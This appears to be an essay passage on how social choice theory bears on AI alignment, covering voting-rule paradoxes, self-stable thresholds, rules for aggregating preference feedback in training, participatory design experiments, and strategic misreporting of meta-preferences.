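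Often several rules pass at once. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The rule drops the narrowest of these results, A over B, so B wins.

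Suppose the same 23 people now vote on whether to use the Borda count, instant runoff or ranked pairs, and care only about who wins. Each person then ranks the rules as they ranked A, B and C. Each rule therefore wins when it is used to count the votes, so the vote doesn't settle which rule to use.

A voting rule can also lose when a group uses it to choose between itself and another rule. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, by Koray and Slinko, gives an example in which two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count picks b, with 9 points to a's 8, while a dictatorship of the first voter would pick a. If the group uses the Borda count to choose between these two rules, the dictatorship wins, because two of the three voters prefer a to b.

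Koray proved that this problem is general. Take any rule that treats all the options alike and picks an option whenever everyone ranks it first. If there are at least three options, the rule will select itself against every possible set of rivals only if it is a dictatorship. (A dictator has no reason to reject the rule that always gives them their first choice.)

Koray and Slinko think this test is too strong to be useful, because a rule has to select itself even when the rivals are ridiculous. They therefore limited the rivals to efficient rules, which never pick an option when there is another that everyone prefers. Even then, the only rules that passed in their main case were dictatorships and an odd rule that picks whichever efficient option one particular voter likes least.

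These results matter less if people have procedural meta-preferences. Two voters who would get their favourite option from a dictatorship might still vote against it because they think it unfair. Koray's test assumes people judge rules only by their results, so it leaves this out. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy that makes the opposite assumption, and they expect a future approach might combine the two.

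### Thresholds that survive their own votes

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study voting rules that set how many votes a change needs. A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold has enough supporters to replace it in a vote held under the current one. This is a weaker requirement than winning against every rival.

Suppose a group of 100 people is choosing between voting thresholds of 51 and 67. If 60 people prefer 51 and 40 prefer 67, neither threshold can be voted out once it is in place, because the 40 fall short of 51 votes and the 60 fall short of 67. But if 70 people prefer 51, they have enough votes to abolish the threshold of 67, so only the threshold of 51 is safe from being voted out.

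| Prefer 51 | Prefer 67 | If the group starts with 51 | If the group starts with 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Changes to 67 | Keeps 67 |
| 60 | 40 | Keeps 51 | Keeps 67 |
| 70 | 30 | Keeps 51 | Changes to 51 |

If between 50 and 66 people prefer the lower threshold, both thresholds are stable. Whoever chose the starting rule has therefore decided which threshold is used, even though most people might prefer the other one.

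In Barbera and Jackson's model, people disagree about thresholds because some expect to want change more often than others do. If everyone had the same chance of supporting any given change, even if it was only 1%, they would all prefer a simple majority, because each would expect to be on the larger side more often than on the smaller one.

Some groups have no stable threshold. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five voters prefer a threshold of 2, one prefers 3 and one prefers 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three voters can lower it to 2, but then the other two can raise it back to 3. If a group rules out thresholds below a majority, at least one stable threshold always exists.

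A group can also have a separate rule for changing its rules. Barbera and Jackson prove that this arrangement is always stable when the group makes ordinary decisions by simple majority and requires unanimity to change that rule. California's arrangement for school bonds was less stable, because bonds needed two thirds of the vote but a simple majority could change this requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, 53.4% of voters supported Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55%.

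Barbera and Jackson stress that they aren't saying which rules are best. A unanimity requirement is stable because one person can block any change, even one that everyone else wants. If a company lets users vote on how its AI system combines their preferences, the users should ask which rule they start with and how many votes it takes to replace it.

### What groups choose

Experiments suggest that people consider more than their own interests when they choose a rule. In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, groups chose a voting rule and then used it. Concern for the group's total payoff was important in choosing the rule, but selfishness seemed to dominate the later voting. When members' situations were asymmetric, groups that chose their own rule did better than groups with a fixed one.

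In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) also let groups choose a rule, to test an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that a stricter rule protects people from decisions they oppose but makes it harder to decide anything. The results fit this argument. The procedure for choosing the rule can also matter. When laboratory groups of three had to agree unanimously on a voting rule, they mostly chose the Borda count, while groups that chose by majority picked a wider variety of rules.

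These experiments involve small groups playing for money, and the rules only combine votes. They don't show what people would want if a system also had to infer their preferences. But they suggest that it makes sense to ask people about the rule before asking about the outcome.

Barbera and Jackson's model supports the same advice. Suppose 60 of 100 people already know that they want a particular change, which needs 67 votes. They would like to lower the threshold to 51, but that also takes 67 votes, and the other 40 have good reason to refuse, so the vote on the rule would split the same way as the vote on the change. People can consider a rule more usefully before they know which side of future disputes they will be on.

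### The voting rules inside AI training

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences or judgments. Arrow's theorem, one of the field's best-known results, explains why developers can't look up the best rule. Kenneth Arrow listed a few natural conditions for turning individual rankings into a collective one, such as putting A above B if everyone does. He proved that only a dictatorship satisfies them all, so any other rule violates at least one, and people can reasonably disagree about which violation is worst.

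*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that developers who pool many people's comparisons are using a voting rule, often unintentionally. The rule tends to resemble a Borda count, because an answer scores high if people prefer it to many other answers.

When answers are scored by their average share of wins against each of the others, adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins when these are the only two options. If a slightly worse copy of B is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the copy, an average of 70%, so B now has the highest score even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Conitzer and colleagues point out that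 near-copies may be common among a chatbot's possible answers, so developers have a practical reason to look for a rule that copies don't affect.

One proposal is to make the rule for combining preferences explicit. For example, several people could rank the same answers, and the developers could combine the rankings with a rule they had openly chosen, then use the result for training. Giving the model written principles instead doesn't avoid the question. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that an AI model's constitution also comes from combining people's views about principles, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between those principles.

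Another approach is to use people's rankings to choose the rule for combining them. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) randomly split the people who gave rankings in half, apply each candidate rule to both halves, and pick the rule whose two results agree best. They reason that a result shouldn't depend too much on who happened to take part. When two large AI conferences had separate panels review the same papers, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers.

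This method makes it harder for a powerful person to switch to a rule that suits them. But people are never asked which rule they want, and a consistent rule can be unfair. If 60% of a population always votes the same way, a rule that gives this majority everything it wants may be very consistent. Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, but someone has to decide whether that protects the other 40% enough.

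### Asking the people affected

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, gave people a much larger part in designing a system. They worked with a service that transports donated food, whose algorithm matches donations with organisations that need them. Sending a donation to a poorer area further away may be fairer but less efficient than sending it to the nearest organisation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's staff each built computer models of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. These participants also helped decide how the system would combine the votes.

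The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also found that taking part made the procedure fairer and improved how the algorithm distributed donations. This is encouraging, but the participants had a shared purpose and knew the service well. Users of a general-purpose chatbot have much less in common, and most would probably not spend several sessions on its design.

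*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes a quicker process, in which people judge each other's values. In a trial, 500 Americans each chose one of three difficult questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. A language model interviewed each person about what they thought mattered in answering the question, and summarised their replies as a value. The model then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.

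The result is a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than which others in a given situation. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then A's win over B also raises D's score. This can raise the ranking of a value that few people think of on their own. On the question about abortion, the value most often expressed by women who had considered having one rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgments. It fell slightly when they counted direct votes instead.

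The process resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition but is more modest, because people judge each step themselves instead of leaving a machine to predict what they would conclude after reflection. About 89% of participants thought their own value was placed fairly after they saw one value that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise.

But participants were judging where their value ended up, not the rule, and nobody asked them whether they would have preferred a simple vote. The language model also wrote the stories to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged people to agree. The researchers didn't test what would happen if participants tried to manipulate the result. They found one small cycle, in which the judgments led back to where they began, and left it out. For conflicts like this, they suggest voting or giving people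 separate models.

Edelman and colleagues argue for collecting people's reasons as well as their votes. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round, the rankings alone make the dispute look like a difference in taste. If the groups also give their reasons, they can debate them and perhaps find a solution both accept. This may also work for some disputes about the rule. The woman and her son might agree on a rule once she explains how unpleasant she finds video C.

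An AI model could also ask people which rule they want. Du tested this with three models and 2,000 sets of ratings, half of them invented and half taken from a film website. In 1,200 of these sets, maximising the two people's total rating led to a different choice from maximising the lower rating. When the prompt didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models nearly always picked an option without asking. When instructed not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they almost never picked an option, and instead explained what each rule would lead to and asked which one to use.

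When the prompt left the choice to the models, they always picked an option, but they used their freedom differently. The table shows how often they chose the option with the highest total:

| Model | Invented ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81.0% | 86.0% |

All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so these differences don't come from mistakes in arithmetic. Repeating the same request changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Two people who let a model choose the rule may therefore get a different answer if they ask again.

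Du's test involved no real pairs of people, and the models asked only one of the two users their question. If the woman is typing, she can choose the rule that gets her D, and her son may never learn that there was another rule. A fairer system would ask both of them, preferably before either had seen the videos. It would also need a way to proceed if they disagreed, such as taking turns.

### Are the results comparable?

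People may disagree about how to infer their preferences as well as how to combine them. Suppose the son wants the app to go by his clicks, while his mother wants it to go by what she says after thinking it over. The app could model each of them by the method that person prefers. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes either having such models vote on each decision or combining them into a single model. Pooling everyone's raw data, as chatbot developers usually do, leaves little room for people to choose their own method.

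Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could choose how to give feedback, such as by comparing options, rating them or writing comments. A language model could then convert the feedback into numerical ratings. This would put the woman's and her son's feedback on one scale, but a 7 inferred from his clicks might not mean as much as a 7 inferred from her words.

Even ordinary ratings have this problem. In the table of five videos, C has the highest total. But the app's designers might reasonably decide that some people tend to give higher numbers than others. They might then rescale the ratings so that each person's favourite counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0. D then wins, by 1.29 to 1.25. The woman and her son feel the same as before, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which scale is right.

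Economists have often used money as a common unit, but Rogowski and John (2024) point out in *Preferences as fairness judgments* that what people are willing to pay depends on what they can afford. In deciding which treatments public health insurance should cover, they would instead treat people's stated preferences as judgments about which principles for such decisions are fair. They would use these judgments to resolve conflicts rather than to maximise a total. Similarly, the woman and her son could agree to take turns without settling whose enjoyment is greater.

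The app could also give each person one vote. The method a person chose would then affect which video their vote went to, but not how much the vote counted. This avoids comparing clicks with words, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Someone who can't bear horror films would have no more say than someone who slightly prefers comedies.

### Can people gain by misreporting their meta-preferences?

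If the app does take strength of preference into account, people may have a reason to lie about which method they want. Say the woman's sister joins them, and they are choosing between a comedy and a documentary. The son's and the sister's clicks each favour the comedy by 2 points. The woman's clicks favour it by 1, but she asks the app to go by her words. A language model scores "I'd much rather watch the documentary" as 5 points for the documentary, so the documentary wins 5 to 4.

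The woman was sincere, but her son may notice that words count for more than clicks. Next time he might ask the app to go by his words too, even if he thinks his clicks are a better guide to his tastes. He would be misreporting his meta-preference, even if everything he said about comedies was true. This would be hard to detect because others can't easily check which method he really prefers. Participants in the music player experiment adapted in a similar way when they learned how the software inferred their tastes.

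Conitzer and colleagues discuss the same problem for ordinary ratings. Suppose two people rate an answer at 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5, but the third person can lower it to 4 by reporting a 0. If the system uses the median (the middle rating) instead, the result is 6 either way. With a median, nobody has a reason to lie if each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own true rating. But under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes benefit from misreporting what they want.

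Meta-preferences complicate even the median's guarantee, because someone may have two candidates for their true rating. Suppose the three relatives share a feed, and the app uses the median to set how many comedy clips it shows per hour. The sister wants 4 and the son wants 5. The woman's considered wish is for 2, but her habits suggest 6. The median is 4 if the app goes by her considered wish and 5 if it goes by her habits. At midnight she tells it to go by her habits. This makes the result worse for her if her true rating is 2, but corrects her earlier request if it is 6. Voting theory can't settle which rating is true, because it starts from the true preferences that the app is trying to identify.

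As a precaution, the app could ask people to choose their method before they know which videos are on offer, and to keep it for a month. The son would then have less to gain from a false answer, since he couldn't easily predict which method would favour him. But someone who made an honest mistake couldn't correct it until the month ended. Giving everyone one vote would remove the reward for choosing whichever method produced the biggest numbers, although people could still choose a method to get a particular result.

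Some requests are about more than how the app interprets the person making them. If the woman asks the app to count her considered wishes twice because she has thought harder than her son, she is asking for power over him, and he should have a say in that.
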